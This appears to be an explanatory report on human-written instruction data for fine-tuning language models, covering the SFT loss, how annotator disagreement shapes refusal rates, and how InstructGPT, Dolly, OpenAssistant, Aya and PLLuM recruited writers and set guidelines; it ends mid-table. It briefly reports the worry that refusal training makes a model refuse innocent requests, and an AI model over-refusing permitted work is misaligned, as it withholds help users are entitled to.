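# Human-Written Instruction Data for Fine-Tuning Language Models

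## What is an instruction pair, and what does training on it change?

An instruction pair consists of a request, called the prompt, and the answer a language model should learn to give, called the response. Several turns in sequence make a dialogue. Developers use large collections of these pairs to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. This training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model continues training but now learns to predict the responses in the collection.

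*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) sorts the instruction pairs built for a family of Polish models by origin. People write the organic pairs, software derives the converted pairs from existing annotated texts and databases, and other language models produce the synthetic pairs. About half of the 77,574 pairs in the training set were organic. A response that a person writes to show the model what to do is called a demonstration. Annotators are the people who write, edit or judge pairs, whether as employees, contractors or volunteers.

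### One prompt, before and after

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the company's base model GPT-3. One of the sample prompts was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of answering, GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

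Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. An exercise for a child often appears in a list of similar exercises, so more exercises are a reasonable prediction. The base model had been trained on plenty of text about the moon landing, but its training had not made an answer the most likely continuation of a request.

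The comparison slightly overstates the effect of instruction pairs, because InstructGPT went through two further training stages after SFT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. An exercise in Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect more clearly. Readers fine-tune a small base model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, on the human-written collection No Robots and print its output every 50 training steps. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

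### From a pair to training text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so software uses a chat template to turn each pair into one sequence before training. The template puts a marker and the speaker's role before each turn and an end-of-turn token after it. The moon-landing pair becomes a user marker, the request, an end-of-turn token, an assistant marker, the answer, and another end-of-turn token. Many templates also allow a system message at the start, where a developer can put the date or standing instructions.

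When someone later uses the model, the software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens one at a time, and the software stops it when it produces the end-of-turn token. A base model hasn't been trained on these turn markers, which is one reason its output tends to continue past the end of an answer.

Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the actual text a low probability. In SFT the loss normally counts only the response. For one pair it is

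$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including its markers, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the $n$ tokens of the response, including the final end-of-turn token. The model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The logarithm is natural. If a response consists of one word and the end-of-turn token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.115. The loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

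*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) calculates a single loss for a whole collection by adding up the losses of all pairs and dividing by the total number of response tokens. A long response therefore carries more weight than a short one.

Lambert points out that this is the same loss developers use in pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage that produces the base model. SFT differs from pretraining in its data, learning rate and masking. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the parameters, and for OLMo 2 its peak was 30 times lower in SFT than in pretraining. Masking leaves the prompt out of the loss, so the model still receives the prompt as input but is not trained to predict what users will type. In a dialogue, developers can include every assistant turn in the loss or only the last one, and in both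 cases they mask the user's turns.

Masking the prompt is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models of one to eight billion parameters, giving prompt and response tokens various weights between 0 and 1 in the loss. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never had the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights scored 6.55% higher on average, in relative terms, with gains ranging from under 1% to about 20%. This average overstates the advantage, because they used the same benchmark scores to pick the best of 35 weightings and to compare it with the usual one. On individual benchmarks, giving the prompt some weight was best in only 43 of 75 cases. More surprisingly, training on prompts alone, with no responses in the loss, often improved instruction following over the base model.

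### What happens when the writers disagree

Suppose a collection contains many requests of one sort, such as how to pick a lock, and that 70% of the responses refuse while 30% answer. Suppose also that nothing in the prompts tells the refused requests from the answered ones. Treat refusing and answering as the only two possible responses, and let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses. A pair with a refusal then has a loss of $-\log p$ and a pair with an answer has a loss of $-\log(1-p)$, so the average is

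$$\bar{L}(p) = -0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$. It is zero when $0.7(1-p) = 0.3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is its lowest point, with an average loss of 0.611. Training therefore moves the model toward refusing as often as its writers did, rather than always giving the majority response. A model that refuses half the time has a loss of 0.693. At 90% refusals the loss is 0.765, and at 99% it is 1.389, because the loss on the less common response becomes very large.

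So if a company wants these requests refused but three in ten annotators overlook the rule, the trained model will answer about three of every ten users who send the same request. This assumes that the software samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them. If it always picks the most likely response instead, all ten users will get a refusal, but what the model has learned stays the same.

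The result holds for any number of possible responses. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising the average loss over several target answers is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the targets' distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. In the lock example, the writers' disagreement accounts for 0.611 of the loss, which no model can remove, and the model that refuses half the time has an additional loss of 0.082.

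The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that SFT minimises the forward divergence, which yields a model that covers everything the demonstrators did. Minimising the reverse divergence lets a model concentrate on some of their behaviour and drop the rest. A developer may want this, but it requires fresh responses from the model during training, so a fixed file of pairs is not enough.

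Real models can learn to give a mixture of answers, at least when someone deliberately trains them towards one. Zhang and colleagues asked three chat models for a random number between 1 and 10, and two of them answered 5 more than 60% of the time. After fine-tuning towards equal shares, all three produced every number at nearly equal rates. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested something closer to ordinary disagreement in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They continued training existing models on invented biographies, in which a thousand of the people appeared with two conflicting facts, such as two different universities. In the last layers of GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the next token rose as probability shifted onto competing answers, whereas in a copy trained on only one version of each biography it kept falling towards zero. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern. This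 is consistent with a mixture, but it doesn't show how evenly the two facts shared the probability.

How closely a model matches the frequencies in its training data depends on the kind of disagreement. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Pure frequency matching would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. In an 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution got 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent false rule and 59.0% when they were random. Even smaller models did not favor the correct solution when errors were random, and one false rule of a different design left the correct solution with 55.6%. If the pattern carries over to fine-tuning, which Krestnikov did not test, training would partly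 filter out annotators' scattered mistakes but mostly preserve a consistent difference in policy between two groups of annotators.

When the wording of the prompts distinguishes the cases, the model can learn a different behaviour for each, and the overall proportions in the training data matter less. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals of toxic requests made up only about 5% of the training pairs, yet the model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. This worked because toxic requests look different from ordinary ones and nearly all the toxic examples showed refusals.

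### Preference data and the order of training

Preference data record which of several responses a person thinks better. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine of the model's responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used these to train a reward model, a second model that scores a response by how much annotators would like it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An instruction pair contains only a response to copy, while a comparison also includes a worse response for the model to avoid.

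Even when the writers disagree, any consensus they have tends to emerge during reinforcement learning. Suppose the same annotators compare a refusal with an answer and 70% prefer the refusal. In the standard reward model that Lambert sets out, the refusal then scores higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning raises the score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the SFT model. At the optimum, the odds of refusing are the SFT model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. A model that refused 70% of the time after SFT will refuse about 84% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as a forward-KL objective that covers all the modes and reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL objective that seeks out one.

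SFT usually comes first because the later stages need a model that already responds to requests. Recipes have grown since 2022, and Lambert documents four that became reference points:

| Recipe | Stages after pretraining, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT on about 13,000 prompts; reward model from rankings on 33,000; reinforcement learning on 31,000 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT on about 1 million mostly synthetic examples; about 1 million preference pairs; reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers |
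| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples; large-scale reinforcement learning; SFT on about 800,000 samples; more reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash and similar recipes | General SFT; separate SFT and reinforcement learning for specialist models; training of one final model to match the specialists |

When more training will follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the point of lowest loss on held-out pairs is not necessarily the best place to stop. Ouyang and colleagues found that, by this measure, their models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations. They made 16 passes anyway because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

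### Where the idea came from

Instruction tuning began with existing research data. Around 2021, natural language processing had hundreds of datasets for separate tasks such as classification or summarisation, each in its own format. Several groups rewrote them as instructions. For example, a film review labelled "positive" can become a prompt that contains the review and asks whether the critic liked the film, with "yes" as the response. According to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, Natural Instructions covered 61 tasks with 193,000 examples, FLAN applied ten templates to each of 62 datasets, and the collection behind the T0 models covered 177 tasks. Models trained on such collections got better at tasks they had not seen.

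Research datasets were built from tasks researchers already had, which differed from what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts people sent to OpenAI's models, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in the research datasets, made up about 18%. They therefore had about 40 contractors write demonstrations for the kinds of requests users made. To compare the two kinds of data, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0, and tested the resulting models against a GPT-3 model that had only had SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the FLAN model's output to the SFT model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The comparison favored the SFT model, because the test prompts came from the same source as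 most of the prompts used for the demonstrations.

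## Who writes the pairs, and how is the work commissioned?

OpenAI hired contractors to write instruction pairs for InstructGPT. The software company Databricks asked its own employees, the OpenAssistant and Aya projects relied on volunteers, and the Polish PLLuM project gave linguists employment contracts. AI companies also pay specialists by the hour to write answers. Most developers don't release their data, so the cases that outsiders can study are not typical. Of the 12 open models that Pęzik and colleagues examined, only Dolly and OLMo came with their instruction data.

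### Testing contractors at OpenAI

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with annotators. Some of the text they would handle was sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful responses and understand how different groups might react to them, so they gave candidates a test with four parts:

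- Flagging: candidates marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
- Ranking: candidates put several model responses to the same customer prompt in order of quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own judgement.
- Writing: candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a careful answer. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7.
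- Self-assessment: candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results, because nobody can score a self-assessment objectively.

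The researchers scored the flagging, ranking and writing parts by their own opinion, so the test selected for shared taste as well as skill. It also concentrated on sensitive requests, which were rare. Annotators later marked only 0.9% of the prompts in the SFT training set as sensitive, against 6.9% of those used to train the reward model. The test was therefore better suited to choosing people to compare responses than people to write ordinary demonstrations.

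Screening seems to have made little difference to how people ranked responses. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to judge model outputs. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The second group produced no training data, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether unscreened people would have written worse demonstrations.

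Once the team was in place, OpenAI trained the annotators for the project, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They still needed requests to answer. Customers of GPT-3 had learned to send it text to continue, such as a list of baby names with the first two filled in, and seldom sent instructions. The annotators therefore wrote three kinds of prompt themselves:

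- Plain prompts were any task an annotator could think of, as long as the tasks varied.
- Few-shot prompts consisted of an instruction with several example queries and their responses.
- User-based prompts followed the uses that people had described when they applied to join the waiting list for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models on demonstrations for these prompts and offered the models to customers on a web page called the Playground. Because the models could follow instructions, customers wrote their prompts as instructions. OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed prompts containing personal information from the training set.

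Annotators wrote 89% of the training prompts for SFT, 20% of those for the reward model and none of those for reinforcement learning. Customers wrote the test prompts in the comparison with FLAN and T0, so the test favored the SFT model less than it might seem.

The figure of 89% also overstates how much the annotators wrote. The researchers built several training examples from a single few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of its queries and responses. Many demonstrations were also short. Half of those for annotators' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, while the median for customers' prompts was 39.

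### A contest at Databricks

Databricks, which sells data and machine-learning software, needed human-written pairs quickly. On March 24, 2023, it had released Dolly, a small model trained on a dataset that contained ChatGPT output. People immediately asked whether they could use the model commercially. Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023) answers "probably not", because OpenAI sought, through its terms of service, to stop anyone from using such output to build a competing model.

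Databricks set up a contest among its about 5,000 employees to write a replacement dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023). Mike Conover, an engineer who worked on Dolly, described the campaign in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*. The chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, emailed thousands of staff twice a day to urge them to take part. Conover's team collected the pairs with Google Forms, and a leaderboard showed who had contributed what.

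The forms covered eight categories. Seven came from the InstructGPT paper, including brainstorming, summarisation and question answering, and the eighth was open to anything. Employees could use information from Wikipedia but no other website, according to Databricks' published description of the data. They also improved each other's examples, as Ghodsi explained in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023).

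Dolly 2.0 came out 19 days after the first version, with about 15,000 pairs. It isn't clear how many people wrote them. The announcement credits more than 5,000 employees, which would be nearly the whole company, while the description of the data says only "thousands". If that many had taken part, they would have written about three pairs each on average. Conover said that a few people contributed far more than the rest, though he thought the skew was milder than it would have been on the open internet.

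Conover thought this was because the writers were colleagues who wanted the company's model to work, "not just a performance of usefulness". Many had also used ChatGPT by then and knew what a good answer from an assistant looked like. One employee wrote four paragraphs in answer to a question about how to build a campfire. Conover valued long answers like this because models trained on short responses tend to give short responses.

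The employees were enthusiastic, but they didn't like every task equally. Good summaries were hard to get because the writer has to read a long passage and think about it. Conover contrasted this with listing the people and places in a Wikipedia passage, which he could more or less do while watching television. A company's staff also have limited expertise. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that his employees worked in 40 countries and many functions, but included very few doctors or musicians. He argued that the data would still suit the business uses he had in mind for Dolly, and hoped that others would add to it.

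### Volunteers, one step at a time

Volunteers require no wages, but they can stop at any moment. OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build a chat assistant, organised its work around that risk. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that offered volunteers one task at a time rather than a whole dialogue to write. The tasks included writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, labelling a message and ranking several replies. If a volunteer left after a single reply, the project kept the reply and someone else could continue from it.

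Several people could reply to the same message, so each opening prompt grew into a tree of replies. Developers can train on any path down from the opening prompt as a dialogue. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 steps, an average of about 46 each. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which people wrote 152,867 and models wrote the rest.

Volunteers liked writing opening prompts so much that the project had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. When Kilcher and colleagues released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 trees were complete, but these contained more than half of all the messages. Replying as the assistant took more work and often some research, but many volunteers called it the most enjoyable task because the topics varied so much.

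The project rewarded volunteers with points, which counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more points than writing an opening prompt. A reply later gained points if other volunteers ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam, which gave people a reason to write well without an employer's supervision.

Publicity largely determined who contributed. English and Spanish dominate the collection. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's roots in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. A small number of users also wrote a large share of the messages, so the headline figure of 13,500 people overstates how many writers a model trained on the data would learn from.

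The year-long Aya project started with a list of 101 languages in which to collect pairs. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the project and looked for fluent speakers, whether or not they knew anything about AI. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The finished dataset contains 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch and produced the other 65,270 by editing existing pairs, some of which were machine translations.

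Small practical decisions affected who could take part. At first, people could sign in only with an account on the chat service Discord, which is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google accounts. They also made the site work on phones, and 46% of users reached it that way. Participation was still uneven. Asian languages accounted for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%, while European languages, 42 of the 101 on the original list, accounted for less than 13.8%.

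Aya volunteers were active on five days on average, usually soon after joining, and only a small fraction took part for the whole year. This left some languages with very few writers. The median language had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages the five most active people supplied every pair, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer did. A model trained on the Zulu pairs therefore learns one person's idea of a good answer. The number of pairs also varied widely, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish.

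Aya also shows what can happen without a screening test. One contributor misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic. The prompts were extracts from texts and the responses were the passages that came next, with no instruction to continue the text. Training on pairs like these makes a model behave like a base model.

Aya's volunteers earned points, which influenced what they wrote. They got two points for writing an original pair and up to three for editing one (one each for rating it, changing the prompt and changing the response). These rules rewarded quantity, so halfway through the project the organisers added a quality score to the leaderboard, based on how other volunteers rated a person's work. They also urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Afterwards, volunteers contributed more pairs and wrote markedly longer responses.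 Singh and colleagues had no comparison group, so these changes may not be entirely due to the score.

### Linguists on the payroll

PLLuM used part of its funding from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs to hire more than 50 annotators, all university graduates, on employment contracts. Most had degrees in linguistics or another humanities subject, and those who wrote technical pairs had studied computer science. The people who reviewed their work had doctorates. New annotators spent four weeks learning the guidelines, and the team then met weekly to discuss current and upcoming tasks.

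A stable team allowed the project to change its plans as it went. Annotators began with simple questions and short writing tasks, and adapted several thousand examples from open research datasets. Many of these examples were simplistic or wrong, so the annotators had to correct them. Once there were enough pairs to train early versions of PLLuM, annotators held conversations with those models and corrected the replies. The models thus helped people produce the next round of data, as the first InstructGPT models had. The annotators compiled more than 3,500 dialogues in this period, averaging about 12 turns each. In total, they wrote or adapted 47,295 pairs.

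Their knowledge of Polish was useful for details that a casual writer might miss. In correct Polish, for example, an email's greeting ends with a comma and the next line starts with a lowercase letter. Some real emails follow this convention and others follow the English one, and early PLLuM models alternated between the two. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach the models the Polish rule and several others. They did not compare these with emails by untrained writers, but any who mixed the two conventions would have reproduced the problem.

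### Specialists by the hour

Employing a team makes sense for steady work in one language, but it is less suited to a developer that needs a geneticist this month and a tax lawyer the next. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit these professionals and supply their work to AI developers. Most of the demand comes from the developers with the largest budgets. The Information reported on documents showing that Mercor's fast growth relied on the biggest AI companies.

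The Information also reports that at least 300 experts earned $100 an hour to answer difficult scientific questions. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200 in pay alone. For one question, the writer had to compare laboratory methods for studying variants in the DNA that regulates genes, give the advantages and limitations of each, and recommend the best one for testing thousands of variants on a fixed budget. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers.

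The job had changed a great deal since InstructGPT, when half the responses to annotators' own prompts were a sentence or less. Screening annotators by their agreement with OpenAI's researchers would also work less well here, because a machine-learning researcher usually cannot tell which of two genetics protocols is better. The developer has to rely more on degrees and professional experience, or pay other specialists to judge the answers.

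An hourly rate is a poor guide to a year's income because this work comes in projects. In May 2024, OpenAI addressed people who had signed up to help train its models but had not received any work. It explained that the right project didn't exist yet and that they would hear when one needed their background. "You're in the database, we promise," it told them, and it invited them to talks by its staff in the meantime. OpenAI could keep many kinds of experts available without paying them to wait, while the experts could not know when the wait would end.

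### Cost, speed, expertise and continuity

The amount each person writes varies enormously between these arrangements:

| Project | Writers | Output | Average per writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 contractors | 12,725 SFT training examples | about 320 |
| Dolly | up to 5,000 employees | about 15,000 pairs | 3 or more |
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 volunteers | 152,867 messages | about 11 |
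| Aya | 2,997 registered volunteers | 204,114 pairs | about 68 |
| PLLuM | over 50 salaried annotators | 47,295 pairs | up to about 950 |

The units are not identical. An OpenAssistant message, for instance, is only half of a pair, and the project's volunteers also spent time labelling and ranking. But the differences in output per writer are large enough to explain much of how each project worked, starting with training. Four weeks of training at 40 hours a week is 160 hours per person. Spread over the 950 pairs per writer at PLLuM, that is about ten minutes a pair. For a Databricks employee who wrote three pairs, it would be more than 50 hours a pair. A project with thousands of occasional writers has to rely on simple forms, short instructions and corrections from other participants.

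Databricks was by far the fastest, because it could reach all of its writers through one mailing list and they already had a reason to help. Another company could copy this only if its staff knew the subjects it needed. Buying the same number of pairs from specialists would take 30,000 hours and cost $3 million in pay, assuming two hours per pair and the rate OpenAI's experts received. That price makes sense for questions that few people can answer, but not for simple requests such as campfire instructions.

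Volunteers were slower and less predictable, but they reached languages that the other projects did not attempt. About 96% of the InstructGPT data was English, and PLLuM concentrated on Polish. Employing a team the size of PLLuM's for each of Aya's 65 languages would take more than 3,000 people. Without one dedicated volunteer, a language such as Zulu might have had no human-written pairs.

The main advantage of a small, paid team is that its members stay. When OpenAI or PLLuM found a misunderstanding, they could explain the problem to the person responsible and expect better pairs the next week. An Aya volunteer who was active for five days might leave before anyone noticed a misunderstanding. But long service helps only if someone reads the work. The Aya contributor who misunderstood the format stayed long enough to submit thousands of items.

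## What are the writers told to write?

Aya's volunteers worked from four short rules. A good pair had no spelling or grammar mistakes, its prompt gave a clear instruction, its response answered correctly in full sentences, and no language model had written any of it. The volunteer who submitted thousands of text extracts broke the rule about clear instructions. The rules left open how many pairs should be recipes and how many legal questions, and whether an answer about medicine needs a warning. A developer who cares about these things has to write a longer specification. It can start with a typology, which lists the kinds of task the collection should contain and the share of each, and then set rules for prompts and responses.

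### Choosing the tasks

Pęzik and colleagues describe PLLuM's typology in unusual detail. It has 12 main types, divided into many subtypes. In the released sample, generation alone has 40 subtypes, including complaints, cover letters and horoscopes.

| Type of task | Example | Share of all human-written pairs | Share of the 1,278 released pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a question about Polish culture | 43% | 6% |
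| Generation | a poem or an email | 25% | 31% |
| Extraction | finding the passage that answers a question | 6% | 6% |
| Programming | correcting faulty code | 6% | 2% |
| Dialogue | small talk or role play | 4% | 10% |
| Language processing | marking the names in a text | 3% | 8% |
| Adversarial | a question with a false premise | 3% | 10% |
| Formatting and visualisation | turning a text into a table | 3% | 7% |
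| Data manipulation | converting a list into structured data | 3% | 7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | explaining an earlier answer | 2% | 4% |
| Translation | finding mistakes in a translation | 1% | 5% |
| Identity | asking the model who made it | 1% | 5% |

PLLuM chose the released sample for diversity, so anyone who copied its proportions would write far fewer knowledge questions than PLLuM did.

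The shares describe the finished collection, not targets set in advance. PLLuM began with a small improvised list of types and added others later. Early on, annotators adapted research examples, including 6,479 from three English question-answering datasets, about 14% of all the human-written pairs. If PLLuM counted them all as knowledge questions, they make up nearly a third of that type, so the 43% share for knowledge questions may partly reflect what was easy to obtain at the start.

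PLLuM's mix of instructions doesn't match what OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators sort those requests, and 45.6% were for generation while only 12.4% were questions to answer from general knowledge. PLLuM had a reason to differ, because it wrote knowledge pairs to reinforce facts from its models' pretraining data.

The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists the seven types of task that Databricks took from the InstructGPT paper. They don't include chat or rewriting, which together made up 15% of requests from OpenAI's customers. Databricks employees could still put a rewriting task in the open-ended category.

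An instruction type's share of the training can also differ a lot from its share of the pairs, because long responses usually carry more weight in the loss. Suppose a generated text averages 300 tokens and an answer to a knowledge question averages 50. In 100 pairs with PLLuM's proportions, the 25 generation pairs would contribute 7,500 response tokens and the 43 knowledge pairs would contribute 2,150.

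### Rules for prompts and responses

PLLuM's annotators followed different standards for prompts and responses. Prompts could be informal, and in dialogues the user's turns did not need correct grammar. Responses had to be in correct, formal Polish unless the task, such as writing an email to a close friend, called for something else. Separate formatting rules covered details such as the punctuation of bullet points and the use of emoticons.

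Many Polish word endings reveal the speaker's gender, so annotators varied the gender in prompts and tried to avoid revealing any in responses. Where they couldn't avoid it, they used masculine forms for the model, because the Polish word *model* is masculine. They used feminine forms if the user asked for them or a role required them.

PLLuM's annotators avoided absolute statements on ethical questions and used phrases such as "it is better not to". A flat prohibition needed a source, such as a regulation with its date. Responses on matters of taste had to be neutral. If asked whether coffee is better than tea, for example, the model should answer that it depends on individual preferences and that both are popular in Poland. The same principle applied to reviews, which had to consist of facts such as the plot, awards and sales figures. This kept the model's opinions out of the response,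 but someone who asks for a film review usually wants to know whether the film is good.

Other rules made writers handle practical details the same way. A quiz needed at least five questions and an answer key. If the user hadn't supplied a phone number for a formal letter, the annotator used a placeholder instead of inventing one. Annotators who adapted English examples replaced people and places with Polish ones and moved the situation into everyday Polish life. The rules on sources were not entirely consistent. Annotators had to include a source when they answered single prompts about what the law forbids, but when they wrote dialogues they had to consult public sources without citing them.

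OpenAssistant was stricter about prompts. Kilcher and colleagues published the full guidelines, which barred typing errors, attempts to override the assistant's purpose, and requests that the assistant could only refuse. Volunteers who followed these rules wrote few prompts that called for a refusal, so a model trained on their work would see few refusals. PLLuM instead commissioned messy prompts, random text, and questions that contained false claims.

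### Help first, or safety first?

Some requests force writers to choose between giving users what they want and protecting them or others from harm. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models, because these were what the researchers "really care about".

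Ouyang and colleagues explain that they left refusals for later work because a response that is too risky in one application may be fine in another, so developers might need to adjust a trained model's refusals. They also feared that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocent ones. These are good reasons for caution, but as a result, annotators wrote demonstrations to one standard and later judged the models by another.

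As an exception, the evaluation instructions let annotators prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAssistant modelled its guidelines on informed consent, the principle that people may take a risk if they understand it. Volunteers had to refuse illegal or highly inappropriate requests but answer many other risky ones with a warning. On subjects such as medicine, law or chemistry, they had to describe the dangers, point out that a language model can be wrong, and tell the user to consult a professional before acting. If a user asked for an opinion, volunteers had to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting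 either as the assistant's own. They could avoid a question only if answering it would break another rule.

A difficult prompt makes the differences easier to see: "My father has dementia and refuses his tablets. Is it wrong to hide them in his food, and how would I do it?" The responses below are illustrations written for this report and do not come from the datasets.

| Guidelines | Illustrative response |
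|---|---|
| InstructGPT, for training data | "No, many carers do this. Crush the tablet between two spoons and stir it into a little yoghurt, so that he swallows the whole dose." |
| OpenAssistant | "Some people put his health first, while others think he should know what he is taking. You can stir a crushed tablet into yoghurt, but crushing makes some medicines dangerous, and hiding them may be illegal. I'm a language model and can be wrong, so speak to his doctor or pharmacist before you do anything." |
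| PLLuM | "It is better not to give an adult medicine without his knowledge, although views differ when a person has dementia. His doctor can advise on this. If the package leaflet permits crushing, one may mix the tablet with a small amount of soft food." |

The InstructGPT response goes straight to the method because the writer puts the user's request ahead of the risks. A careful annotator might still mention that some tablets are unsafe to crush, since that also helps the user, but the order of priorities doesn't require it. OpenAI's evaluators would probably rank this response last because medical advice is high-stakes.

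In the OpenAssistant response, the two opinions at the start come from the rule about viewpoints. The response explains the method because of the rule against dodging questions, and everything after that comes from the rule about high-risk subjects. In the PLLuM response, "it is better not to" comes from the rules on ethical questions, and "one may" comes from the formal register. But PLLuM's published rules don't settle whether the annotator should explain the method. Another annotator could follow the same rules and leave it out, so the collection could contain both kinds of response.

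### Copying from the examples

Guidelines often include sample pairs, because a description alone can leave writers unsure what to produce. Databricks gave its employees examples for each category, according to a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal. But writers also copy features of the examples that they weren't meant to copy.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how often crowdworkers' writing shared a pattern with the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 English datasets, mostly collections of questions written to train and test language models. For each dataset, they read the examples and identified the most common pattern of two or more words, then used software to search for it in the questions the crowdworkers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions.

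Some writers repeated a pattern more often than it appeared in the sample questions they saw. Quoref is a dataset about working out which person or thing a passage refers to, a task that allows many kinds of question. About 36% of its sample questions asked for a name, in forms like "What is the name". Of the questions crowdworkers wrote, 57% in the training set and 60% in the test set did so.

The averages may overstate or understate how much people copied. For several datasets, the pattern was "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin anyway. But Parmar and colleagues counted only one pattern per dataset and could not detect subtler imitation, such as a shared tone.

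In a small experiment, ten graduate students in natural language processing took surveys that asked them to write five questions for each of two tasks. The instructions came either with or without examples.

| Task and pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| How long events last: "how long" | 68% | 38% |
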